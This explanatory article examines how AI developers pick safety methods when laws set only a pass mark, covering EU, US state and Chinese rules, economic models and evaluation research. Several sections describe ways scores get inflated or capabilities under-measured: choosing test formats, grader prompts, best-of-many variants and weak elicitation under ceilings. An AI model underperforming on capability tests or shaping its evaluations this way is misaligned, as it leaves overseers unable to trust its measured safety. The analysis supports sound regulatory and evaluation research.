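# How AI developers choose among safety methods when a rule sets only a pass mark

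## Rules that fix a safety result and leave the method open

Governments can regulate a product's safety by setting a measurable result and letting the firm choose how to reach it, by naming the equipment or method the firm must use, or by requiring the firm to plan and document how it handles risk. Since the early 2020s, lawmakers have faced this choice for artificial intelligence (AI), particularly for the large general-purpose models that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build. When a rule sets only the result, the developer picks the safety method, and several methods may reach the same result at very different costs and with very different effects outside the test.

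### Three kinds of rule

An exhaust limit is an everyday example of a rule that fixes a result. *Performance Standards vs. Design Standards* (Montgomery, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2019) describes a rule under which every car built after a given year must meet an emission standard, by any means the manufacturer chooses. The required result is a *pass mark*, a measured level that the firm must reach, with no further reward for exceeding it. (Lawyers and economists mostly write "performance standard"; "outcome threshold" means the same.) Following David Hemenway, who wrote on the subject in 1980, the paper divides such rules into a requirement in words (clean exhaust), a criterion in numbers (so many grams per kilometre) and a test that shows whether the car meets the criterion. The test deserves as much attention as the number, because a limit in grams means little until somebody has settled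 how fast the car runs and how warm the engine is during the measurement.

A *prescriptive rule* specifies the method or equipment to use. For cars, it might require a particular type of catalytic converter, the device that makes exhaust gas less toxic. An inspector can check compliance by looking under the car, but that alone won't show whether the air is cleaner.

A *management-based rule* requires the firm to plan, document and review its own handling of risk. Food law works this way in many countries. A sandwich factory, for example, has to work out where contamination could get in, write down how it will control each risk, keep records, and revise the plan when something goes wrong. The inspector reads the plan and the records, and will probably also check that the fridge is below a maximum temperature, which is a pass mark.

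Most real rules combine a pass mark with prescribed methods. Montgomery and colleagues place pass marks and prescriptive rules at two ends of a spectrum, according to how much discretion the firm keeps. One of them often heard at the US Federal Aviation Administration that the purest performance standard is "Be safe." That is too vague to be much use, so regulators add detail, and with enough detail a pass mark becomes hard to distinguish from a prescriptive rule. An American court remarked in 1988, in *Wood v. General Motors*, that requiring drivers to be able to see in the dark is not very different from requiring headlights. Montgomery and colleagues reply that infrared might one day be cheaper than headlights. A detailed test can also make a pass mark prescriptive. The US Environmental Protection Agency let engine makers choose how to cut nitrogen oxides, but over the years it specified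 the emissions test in such detail that manufacturers now employ teams of engineers to follow it.

Writers on AI policy often distinguish instead between principles and rules. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) give the example of a principle that "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", where "frontier" means the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. They contrast it with a rule that developers must fine-tune their models using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce the kind of answers that people rate highly. Principles and rules sit on a scale of how specific a requirement is. A pass mark has no single place on that scale because it specifies the result precisely but leaves the method open.

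### How an AI model gets a safety score

The usual way to measure an AI model against a pass mark is a safety evaluation. The tester gives the model a set of prompts (questions or instructions) and grades each reply. For a chatbot, the set might hold 1,000 questions, some asking for help with a crime and others inviting abuse of an ethnic group. The grader might be a person, a keyword filter or another AI model with written instructions. The score is the share of graded replies that are acceptable, so 900 acceptable replies out of 1,000 make 90%.

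The score is easy to calculate, but it depends largely on the tester's choices: which questions to ask, what counts as an acceptable reply, and how many replies to draw for each question, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. It also depends on chance. If the 1,000 questions are a random draw from a larger bank, a measured 90% has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), a little under one percentage point. A model whose true rate is 89% will therefore clear a 90% bar in about one test out of six, so a developer free to repeat the test with newly drawn questions would need about six attempts on average to pass.

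A fixed list of questions is also an easy test, because people who want something harmful from a chatbot will rephrase the request, invent a story around it, and insist. A *red team* is a group of people, or an automated program, that deliberately tries to provoke unsafe behaviour. The *red-team pass rate* is the share of those attempts that the system withstands. If N attempts produce k unsafe replies, the rate is 1 − k/N, so 12 unsafe replies in 400 attempts give a pass rate of 97%.

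A rule that sets a percentage but doesn't define what counts as one attempt leaves much of its strictness undecided. Suppose a model withstands any single attempt with probability 0.97, and an attacker may try ten variants of the same request. If the attempts are independent, the model withstands all ten with probability 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.74. It would then score 97% if the tester counts single attempts, but about 74% if the tester counts requests that survive all ten tries. Real attempts are not independent, because a skilled attacker learns from failures and some requests fail whatever the wording, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 74%.

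### Floors and ceilings

The scores described so far measure good behaviour, and a rule that uses one sets a *floor*, the minimum score a model must reach. Other evaluations measure how well a model can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network or help a novice grow a pathogen. A rule that uses one of these sets a *ceiling*, a score the model must stay below. In practice, developers mostly treat a ceiling as a trigger for adding safeguards.

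Careless testing makes the model look safer than it is in both cases. A careless red team finds few failures, which lifts the safety score over the floor. Weak *elicitation*, the work of drawing out everything a model can do, produces a low capability score, which keeps the model under the ceiling.

Refusals count differently in floor tests and ceiling tests. When a model declines to help build a bomb, a floor test counts the refusal as safe behaviour. In a ceiling test, the same refusal leaves it unclear whether the model could have done the task. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, cites an evaluation from the system card (the technical document that accompanies a model's release) of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI counted refusals as successes, on the cautious assumption that a model which declines could have done the task. A hypothetical model that completes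 30 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails at 20 and refuses 50 would score 30% if refusals count as failures, 60% if the tester leaves them out, and 80% if they count as successes. It would stay under a ceiling of 50% only if refusals count as failures.

### Who sets the bar in AI rules

Most numbers in AI laws have nothing to do with test results. Some determine whom the law covers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (steps of arithmetic). The drafters of the EU's code of practice, whose statement appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, expected only about 5 to 15 companies to fall under the resulting duties. California's Senate Bill 53, as archived in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts its heavier duties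 on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Other numbers in SB 53 help define a catastrophic risk, which must involve contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, but they describe a harm rather than a score that a developer must reach.

Apart from those numbers, China's is the only one of the five main regimes in force or proposed in December 2026 that contains a safety score set by a government. Its national standard on generative AI services, GB/T 45654-2025, requires, among other figures, that at least 90% of a model's sampled answers to test questions be acceptable. The standard also regulates training data, so it too mixes rules about results with rules about method, but its figures for answers are pass marks in the full sense.

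The EU requires testing and leaves the criteria to developers. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and mitigate the risks, but it does not set a score. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives the detail. Each signatory writes its own safety framework, which must describe and justify the company's "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and the risk tiers they use, and outline the safeguards for each tier. Under Commitment 4, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, the signatory then judges its model against those criteria and decides whether to go ahead.

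This freedom has limits. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that the company must define measurable tiers in advance, so it can't loosen its tolerance just before a release. A European developer therefore works under something like a ceiling, which it sets itself. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. Martino Lena objects that the Office still enforces criteria that providers largely write themselves, and that the Code leaves open what counts as an adequate justification of them. But the Code states that adherence to it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act, so the Office could still find a company with lax criteria in breach even if it followed the Code.

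California's law is looser. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework describing how it approaches several matters, including "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The developer sets its own thresholds and may change them, provided it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. An analysis for the California State Assembly called the bill's approach "very light-touch" and much narrower than that of SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the reasoning behind this approach. Companies hold much of the technical expertise, so they design the risk management and disclose their evidence, and public bodies check their claims. New York and Illinois have since adopted similar legal frameworks.

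An earlier text of New York's RAISE Act, available on the legal site Counsel Stack, required developers to "implement appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". This sets a required result but no number, so it is closer to "Be safe" than to an exhaust limit. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). An amending bill from the New York State Senate repealed the article and brought the law into line with California's instead of adding a measurable bar. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027 and again refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer".

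A safety standard that a company sets for itself can still be legally binding. Under Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework risks a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A state office may also write implementing rules, but the examples in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) all concern reporting and publication rather than scores.

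Australia has so far only announced a law. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said on 10 November 2026 that frontier companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents rapidly, and that a new regulator would enforce these duties through significant penalties. In *Australian AI regulation*, the law firm Lander & Rogers expects legislation to reach Parliament early in 2027. The announced law would require companies to let others test their models, but the government has not named a result that a model must achieve.

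Governments, then, very rarely set numeric safety bars. Smaller ones may exist elsewhere, since Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, count over 1,200 AI bills in US state legislatures in 2025 alone, almost 150 of which became law, on subjects from deepfakes to hiring. But setting a numeric bar is hard anywhere, because somebody has to turn the aim into a quantity. For fairness, Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have identified at least 21 mathematical definitions, many of them mutually exclusive. Colorado's legislature used a standard of "reasonable care" rather than a number in its 2024 law against discriminatory AI.

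Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators begin mostly with broad principles and close oversight. They argue that nobody yet understands the risks well, that many safety practices are immature, and that regulators are better at judging a company's practices than at writing detailed rules. They expect regulation to become more rule-based over time, which would probably mean more numerical pass marks. Outside China, thresholds in companies' own frameworks already work much like pass marks when the law holds the companies to them.

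### The case for pass marks

American regulators have preferred pass marks for decades, at least in written policy. A 1993 executive order told federal agencies to specify performance objectives and let firms decide how to meet them. The Office of Management and Budget, in its guidance, calls performance standards "generally superior" to design standards. Montgomery and colleagues share this preference and explain the reasons for it.

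The main one concerns who knows what. A firm knows its own costs, and a regulator mostly does not. Suppose two developers must reach the same safety score. One of them could get there by improving the filter on its chatbot's replies for $2 million, or by retraining the model for $5 million, and the other faces the opposite costs. Under a pass mark each takes its cheaper route and together they spend $4 million. A rule that requires filters costs them $7 million for the same score. (The example assumes that the two routes are equally safe outside the test, which is a large assumption.)

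Pass marks also leave room for new methods. A prescriptive rule can lock in a technique that has stopped working well, which is a bigger concern for AI than for catalytic converters. A law that named reinforcement learning from human feedback would keep developers using it even after they had found something better. Regulators sometimes add a clause to prescriptive rules that lets a firm use an alternative if it proves the alternative is equivalent, but the firm then bears the expense and uncertainty of proving it. The recitals of the European Commission's Code similarly recognise that a company advances the state of the art when it shows equal or better safety by more efficient means.

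A rule that names a technology can also lead to favouritism, because it guarantees a market to whoever sells that technology, and firms lobby for such rules. A pass mark is harder to tailor to one company.

Small firms, however, may not want the freedom to choose a method, because searching for a way to comply costs money and some would rather have instructions. This objection matters little for the EU and Californian rules, whose main duties fall on a handful of rich companies, but it matters more in China, where the standard also covers small chatbot services.

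A more serious doubt is whether evidence supports these rules. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, writes in The Regulatory Review's *On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards* that their supposed superiority "remains largely theoretical, even conjectural". They work only if an agency can specify, measure and monitor the performance it wants, and it may specify too little. US regulators once required medicine bottles to pass a test of child resistance. Manufacturers complied with caps that adults couldn't open easily either, so adults left the bottles open, and the risk of child poisoning rose. It took regulators years to add a second pass mark, which required that adults be able to open the bottle. China's standard similarly sets both a minimum for acceptable answers and a limit on *over-refusal*, the share of harmless questions that a chatbot declines.

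## Why a pass mark favours the cheapest method that clears it

An AI developer facing a pass mark can estimate what each safety method costs and run the test, but the rule doesn't reward any extra safety outside the test.

A small model makes this precise. Each method has a cost c, a test score s and a *robustness* r, which here means the share of untested cases in which the system behaves safely. The regulator sets a bar b and checks only whether the score reaches it. A developer that cares only about its own costs then has a simple problem:

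minimise c, subject to s ≥ b

Robustness doesn't appear in that problem, although it determines how much harm the public suffers.

### Three methods and one bar

In this example with invented numbers, a developer can choose among three methods, and cost and harm are both measured in millions of dollars. Harm is $20 million times the share of untested cases in which the system behaves unsafely. With method A, that share is 40%, so the harm is $8 million.

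| Method | Cost | Test score | Safe in untested cases | Harm | Cost plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 94 | 60% | 8 | 9 |
| B | 3 | 93 | 85% | 3 | 6 |
| C | 8 | 96 | 92% | 1.6 | 9.6 |

Method B is best for society as a whole, with a total cost of 6. If the pass mark is 90, all three methods pass, and the developer picks A because it costs the developer least.

Moving the pass mark doesn't help, because no pass mark leads the developer to choose B. At any level up to 93, all three methods pass and the developer still picks A. Just above 93, B fails while A still passes. Above 94, only C passes, so a pass mark of 95 forces the developer to use it, at a total cost of 9.6. That is slightly worse than A, because the developer spends 7 more to spare the public 6.4 of harm.

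More generally, a pass mark can steer a cost-cutting developer to a method only if every cheaper method scores lower on the test. B fails this condition because A is both cheaper and higher-scoring. If B scored 95 instead of 93, a pass mark of 94.5 would lead the developer to choose B. The example therefore depends on a test that ranks A above B even though B is safer. How often real tests do this is an empirical question, and in at least one experiment, described in a later section, the more robust method was also the cheaper one.

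The developer's choice changes if it has to bear part of the harm. Call its share λ. The developer now minimises c plus λ times the harm, which comes to 1 + 8λ for A and 3 + 3λ for B. B becomes cheaper when 5λ exceeds 2, that is, when the developer bears more than 0.4 of the harm. It never switches to C, because C beats B only if λ is above about 3.6, and a share can't exceed 1. A developer that bears all the harm therefore picks B without the regulator having to know anything about the three methods. (A regulator could also reward results above the bar, for example through an auction among developers, but a plain pass mark does neither.)

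A higher bar can undo this. Suppose the developer bears half the harm and the bar is 90. B then costs it 4.5 and A costs it 5, so it picks B. If the regulator raises the bar to 94 to be more careful, B fails by one point. The developer must then choose between A at 5 and C at 8.8, so it goes back to A, and harm rises from 3 to 8.

The model leaves out a lot. Scores vary by chance, so a sensible developer aims somewhat above the pass mark, but it can gain that margin with the same test-specific training it used to reach the mark. The developer may also know little about r, because behaviour in untested cases is hard for anyone to measure. Even bearing a large share of the harm would then give it only a weak reason to choose B.

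### Work that the test measures and work that it misses

Besides choosing from a fixed set of methods, a developer divides its staff and computing power between work that raises the score and work that doesn't. The standard economic treatment of that problem is Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), which studies an employer who pays someone to do several tasks when some of the results are easy to measure and others are not.

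Their opening example is teachers' pay. Some reformers wanted to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores, expecting them to work harder. Critics replied that teachers would drop whatever the tests didn't cover, such as curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing well. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the critics can be right even if the test is accurate and teachers respond strongly to money. In fact the strong response is part of the problem. When pay for the tested subject goes up, an hour spent on anything else costs the teacher more in lost pay. (Some teachers found a shorter route. In 1989 a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught having passed pupils the answers to a statewide test.)

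They also work out how strong the reward should be. Suppose an employer can measure the first task exactly and the second not at all, and the worker does some of both. In simplified notation, the best rate of pay for the first task is

v₁ − v₂ × (k / m)

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task, m is how quickly effort on the second task gets harder as the worker does more of it, and k is how much effort on one task adds to the difficulty of the other. If v₁, v₂ and m are all 1 and the tasks don't affect each other (k = 0), the best rate of pay for measured results is the full value of 1. If the tasks compete (k = 0.5), the best rate falls to 0.5. If work on one makes the other easier (k = −0.5), it rises to 1.5. If the tasks compete (k = 0.5) and the second matters three times as much (v₂ = 3), the best rate is −0.5, which means the employer should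 penalise good measured results.

Holmstrom and Milgrom use a similar argument to explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, even though delays are common. A homeowner can measure delay but not attention to detail. If a careless job is worth nothing, and the builder can shift effort freely from care to speed, then any bonus for speed ruins the job and a fixed fee is best. They assume that people do some good work without a bonus because, up to a point, they don't mind working. Commercial builders do often face deadline penalties or bonuses, which Holmstrom and Milgrom say is because commercial buyers can better specify and check quality.

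Unlike a rate of pay, which rewards every extra point, a pass mark rewards a developer only for reaching it. If the government sets the bar at 90, a developer that would have scored 97 anyway has no reason to move staff off other safety work, but one that would have scored 88 might move everyone. The multitask result therefore suggests that a bar distorts effort more when it is hard to reach.

It matters just as much whether the method used to raise the score helps or hinders other safety work. Training a model to recognise harmful requests in general raises the score and also makes other safety work easier. Drilling the model on likely test questions takes up staff and computing power that could have gone to that other work.

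Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to give one worker the most easily measured tasks, with stronger rewards for results, and another worker the remaining tasks. An AI company could copy this by giving a separate team a safety budget that doesn't depend on test scores. A regulator would have trouble requiring it, though, since the company's managers can move money between the two teams.

Evidence from inside Anthropic fits the idea of competing tasks. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, first adopted in 2023, links levels of model capability to the safeguards they require, so it works like a pass mark that the company sets for itself. Holden Karnofsky, who led the policy's 2026 rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic's effort to meet its own security standard went largely into protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which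 a thief could copy) and limiting how much data could leave its systems. He worries that this led the company to underinvest in the "unsexy" side of security, meaning many small improvements that protect against all sorts of threats. This is one insider's account, and Karnofsky had been pushing to change the policy for about a year, so he probably emphasizes the old version's faults. The account is still useful because companies rarely say publicly what a safety target crowded out.

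### When two companies share the work

For many AI products, a large developer trains a general-purpose model and a second company adapts it for a particular use, such as summarising doctors' notes. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use game theory to study what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. They call the first company the generalist and the second the specialist.

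The regulator first announces the minimum levels. The generalist then invests in safety and performance. The specialist sees the result and can add to either but can't reduce them. The product's revenue rises with both safety and performance, and the two companies split that revenue. If either company refuses to take part, neither earns anything. Each company chooses whatever is most profitable for it, and the generalist can predict how the specialist will respond.

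Laufer and colleagues also solve a simpler version with safety alone. Suppose each unit of final safety brings in revenue of 1, the two companies split revenue equally, and each pays a cost equal to the square of the safety it adds. With no regulation, each adds 0.25, because adding more would cost a company more than its half of the extra revenue. Final safety is then 0.5, and each company receives 0.25 in revenue and pays 0.0625, for a profit of 0.1875.

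Now the regulator requires the specialist's finished product to reach 0.4. The product already reaches 0.5, but under the rule its safety falls to 0.4, because the generalist earns more by no longer investing in safety. If the generalist invests nothing, the specialist must supply all 0.4 itself, at a cost of 0.16. It still does so, because its half of the revenue is 0.2, which leaves a profit of 0.04. The generalist also receives 0.2 but spends nothing, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2.

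The generalist couldn't have done this without the rule. If it had invested nothing in an unregulated market, the specialist would still have added only 0.25, and the generalist would have earned 0.125. The rule guarantees that the specialist will make up the difference. With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety. A minimum just above 0.5 raises safety, but the specialist then provides nearly all of it.

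Regulating both companies works much better. If the generalist must reach 0.3 and the finished product 0.6, each company adds 0.3 and earns 0.21. The product is safer and both companies earn more than they would without regulation. Without a rule, both would gladly promise the extra effort beforehand, but the specialist would break its promise once the generalist had invested, and the generalist would know this in advance.

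In the full game, with performance included, Laufer and colleagues prove that there is a minimum that lowers safety when applied only to the specialist, provided that costs are quadratic, as in the example, and both companies would have invested in both safety and performance without the rule. The proof covers cases where safety work makes performance more expensive, up to a limit that they calculate. The problem remains when the companies negotiate their shares of revenue after learning the rule. In 49,686 simulated games, the researchers tried three standard ways of choosing the split and found harmful minimums under each. They found none when the rule applied only to the generalist.

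The proof makes the strong assumptions that both companies know each other's costs, neither has competitors, and the specialist can't make the model less safe. The last is doubtful, and Laufer and colleagues themselves cite research in which further training weakened a model's safeguards. The proof also assumes that buyers pay for safety, because otherwise the companies wouldn't invest in it voluntarily and a weak rule would have no such investment to displace.

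The most important assumption for pass marks is that the regulator measures real safety. The generalist in this game cuts back on safety work even though nobody is gaming a test, so this effect is separate from the developer's preference for A over B. The two could easily occur together, because a specialist that suddenly has to do all the safety work has a strong reason to look for the cheapest method that passes.

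In Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, Laufer compares the problem to a law that makes restaurants inspect every ingredient but puts no duties on their suppliers, who may then relax their own checks. Laufer adds that the model doesn't measure any existing law. The EU's AI Act puts duties on both upstream and downstream companies, and California's SB 53 regulates large upstream developers, so neither has the structure that is most worrying under the model.

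### What pushes developers above the bar

A developer might still choose B for reasons unrelated to the rule. In the three-method example, B costs 2 more than A and is safe in an extra 25 cases out of 100. The developer will therefore choose B if each extra percentage point of robustness is worth more than 0.08 to it, whether through avoided lawsuits, extra sales or its own principles.

Liability is the most direct of these, because a court that makes a developer pay for harm is in effect setting λ. But λ can easily end up below 0.4. If victims can prove in half of all cases that the model caused their loss, and recover 70% of it when they do, λ is 0.35 and the developer stays with A. A company also can't pay out more than it has, so liability is weakest for the very large harms that worry most AI lawmakers. Laufer and colleagues point to a 1993 model by Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore in which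 liability doesn't necessarily discourage innovation, contrary to a common objection.

A fine for breaking the rule, by contrast, doesn't rise with the harm. New York's fines, for example, stop at $3 million per violation. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $7.6 million an hour, so the maximum fine per violation is less than half an hour's revenue. Such a fine may still help enforce the pass mark, particularly if the publicity hurts, but it gives the company no reason to exceed it.

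Customers could pay extra for robustness, but they have trouble seeing it. As Laufer points out in Fast Company Middle East, a company that builds on somebody else's model can't easily identify the weaknesses it has inherited. Customers do notice straight away when a safeguard interrupts their work. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that Anthropic promoted its new models partly by promising fewer interruptions, with 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer on cybersecurity. OpenAI warned customers that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistakenly flag legitimate work and slow or stop it.

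A more accurate filter can reduce interruptions without reducing safety, because it produces fewer false alarms. But the commercial pressure is clearly just to reduce the number of interruptions. If method B annoyed enough customers to lose the developer another 1 in revenue, the share of harm needed to make the developer choose B would rise from 0.4 to 0.6.

Reputation probably matters more to an AI company than to most firms. Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing includes the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the risks to the business (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A well-publicised disaster would hurt any developer. But reputation depends on failures that people hear about and can trace to a particular model, so a weakness that nobody has found yet does not harm it.

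Publishing more detail about safeguards can give a company a reason to keep protections even when removing them wouldn't affect a test score. After Anthropic released a report explaining its safeguards against misuse, Karnofsky often heard colleagues object to a proposed change because they would have to explain it in the next update. This effect depends on someone outside the company reading the reports carefully and on other companies publishing something comparable.

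Selling in several markets can also raise standards. Suppose our developer enters a second country, where B passes the test and A fails. It could use A at home and B abroad, for a total cost of 4. If the whole cost of a method is a one-off development cost, using B everywhere costs only 3, so the home country gets the more robust method even though its test doesn't require it. If the developer must pay the full cost in each country, using B everywhere costs 6, so it keeps A at home. The two options cost the same when two thirds of B's cost is one-off.

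Scale also changes which method is best. If costs are paid only once and there are four countries of equal size, cost plus harm is 33 for A, 15 for B and 14.4 for C, so the expensive method, C, is slightly better than B.

A developer's ability to keep its markets separate depends on the safeguard. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. Laufer recounts that Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it temporarily withdrew the models from everyone. A filter on replies is easier to adjust for each customer. Karnofsky mentions that Anthropic works with partner platforms to keep the same filters running there, and that it considers customers' requests for exemptions. A change to the model itself is harder to confine to one country, so this force should favour safety a developer trains into the model over safety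 it adds afterwards.

That leaves conviction, where the people in charge care enough about the harm to spend money preventing it. In the model, this is the same as choosing to bear a share of the harm that no court has imposed. Anthropic is a useful test because it has unusually strong formal reasons to do this. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the company must by law balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a public benefit, the responsible development of advanced AI. This duty permits spending on B but doesn't set an amount.

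Anthropic has accepted a real setback at least once to keep its safeguards. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk, in effect blacklisting it, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the reason was Amodei's refusal to remove safeguards from the company's model. *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure*, the Straight Arrow News article that reports this, also suggests that analysts could consider the company slow and "too safe" if OpenAI releases a more powerful chatbot.

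Anthropic's work against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, is another example. Karnofsky believes the company's models became much harder to jailbreak on a few dangerous subjects, chiefly chemical and biological weapons, than they would have been without its scaling policy. Researchers built new filters, and many departments had to cooperate to install them, run them cheaply and deal with complaints. No government had required this, but the staff were working towards a published target, so it is also evidence that an ambitious but achievable target can concentrate effort. Karnofsky isn't sure the result was worth all the attention it received.

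The next level of the same policy did some harm because its standard was too hard to meet. Staff generally understood it to require protection against hackers backed by governments, which Karnofsky saw no way to achieve in time without pausing development, possibly for years. Declaring that a model had crossed the relevant capability threshold would therefore have been very disruptive, and the easiest way to comply was to conclude that it hadn't. Karnofsky felt an "enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

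Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause on its own when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company argued that it would fall behind less responsible developers if it slowed down alone, and that the old policy had discouraged it from declaring thresholds crossed. Mowshowitz similarly infers from the company's October filing that Anthropic will unilaterally accept outside evaluators inside the company but will slow development only if the whole industry does, and that it plays down to investors how much it would give up for safety. So a developer may well pay the difference between A and B out of conviction when it is a modest sum of money, but conviction is a much less reliable motive when the more robust method takes long enough for a competitor to get ahead.

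## The methods a developer can choose from and what each costs

Real versions of methods A, B and C range from rewording a test to training the model again from scratch on different data. Few developers publish what their safeguards cost. Most of the published figures come from Anthropic or from researchers working with fairly small models, so they are only a rough guide to a large developer's costs.

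### Choosing what to submit

The cheapest way to raise a score is to change the test conditions rather than the model. A developer that runs its own evaluation picks the model version, the instructions that go with each question, the question format and the grader.

Question format can decide whether a model passes. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave models the same questions in multiple-choice and open form. The open format raised the score by 4.8 percentage points on a test of social bias and by 19.6 points on a test of sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. One model scored 90% on the bias test with answer options and 99% without them, so it would miss a 95% pass mark only in the multiple-choice format. Gringras used an AI grader only for the open questions, so the gaps come from the whole testing procedure and don't mean that the models became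 safer.

The software around a model also affects its safety score. Gringras ran six leading models directly and inside three *scaffolds*, programs that organise a model's work on a task, producing 60,112 scored evaluations. Two scaffolds barely changed the average safety score. The third, which splits a question among several copies of the model and merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points, largely because most of the copies no longer received the answer options. On the sycophancy test, the same scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. A developer therefore can't easily predict which set-up will make its model look safest, but it can try several to find out.

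The instructions given to an AI grader also affect a model's score. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) compares 12 versions of one grader's instructions. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that the grader classed as harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. If a rule required 80% of replies to be acceptable, the model would pass with 86.7% under the most lenient version and fail with 62.5% under the strictest. Rephrasing alone caused most of the variation. Across the models tested, the harmful rate moved by an average of 10.8 points when only the phrasing changed, and by 13.4 when the structure and framing could change too.

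A developer can also test many versions of a model and submit the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documents a few companies doing this on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking in which users vote for the better of two answers. The companies tested many variants privately and published only the winner. In a simulation with an average score of 1,200, testing 20 variants added about 50 points to the best score. Picking the highest of several noisy results inflates any score, including a safety score, though Chatbot Arena itself doesn't measure safety.

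Some of these choices have legitimate uses. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, argue that companies should test a model both before and after adding safeguards, because the first test measures dangerous capabilities and the second measures whether the safeguards work. A rule that just says "the model" leaves the developer to pick whichever version scores better. (China's standard removes part of this choice by requiring tests of the model's raw output.)

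### Weak elicitation under a ceiling

When a rule sets a maximum score instead of a minimum, the developer wants the model to score low. Thorough elicitation costs money and makes the model more likely to exceed the maximum, so the cheap way to comply is to put little effort into testing.

The effect is clearest for computing budgets. Testers usually limit how many *tokens*, or word fragments, a model may read and write during a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised that limit to between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance, and let models revise and resubmit their answers. Scores rose substantially on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions where the limit went from 64,000 tokens to 5 million, and on tests of advanced mathematics, computer work and hacking.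 Newer models reached higher scores with large budgets, so testing a new model with a budget that was adequate for an older one may miss much of what it can do.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found in its own hacking tests that models solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of 10 million tokens or more. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Suppose a model completes 40% of dangerous tasks with 1 million tokens and gains 4 points per doubling. It would score 48% with 4 million tokens and 52% with 8 million, so a developer facing a 50% ceiling would pass if it stopped at 4 million but fail if it paid for 8 million.

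In a testing exercise described in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model regularly ran out of tokens, but a much larger budget hardly improved its results on a set of hacking tasks. It seems to have spent the extra tokens unproductively. McFadyen and colleagues add that small budgets help show what a poorly funded attacker could do. A low token limit is therefore a problem mainly when the ceiling is meant to protect against well-funded attackers, or when the score was still rising when the tester stopped.

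Besides setting a budget, a tester trying to elicit a model's capabilities can give it tools, allow repeated attempts, improve the instructions after studying failures, or use a "helpful-only" version that the developer has trained not to refuse. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers had reported about their elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each described several techniques. It lists the other five (Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba) as "Not Mentioned".

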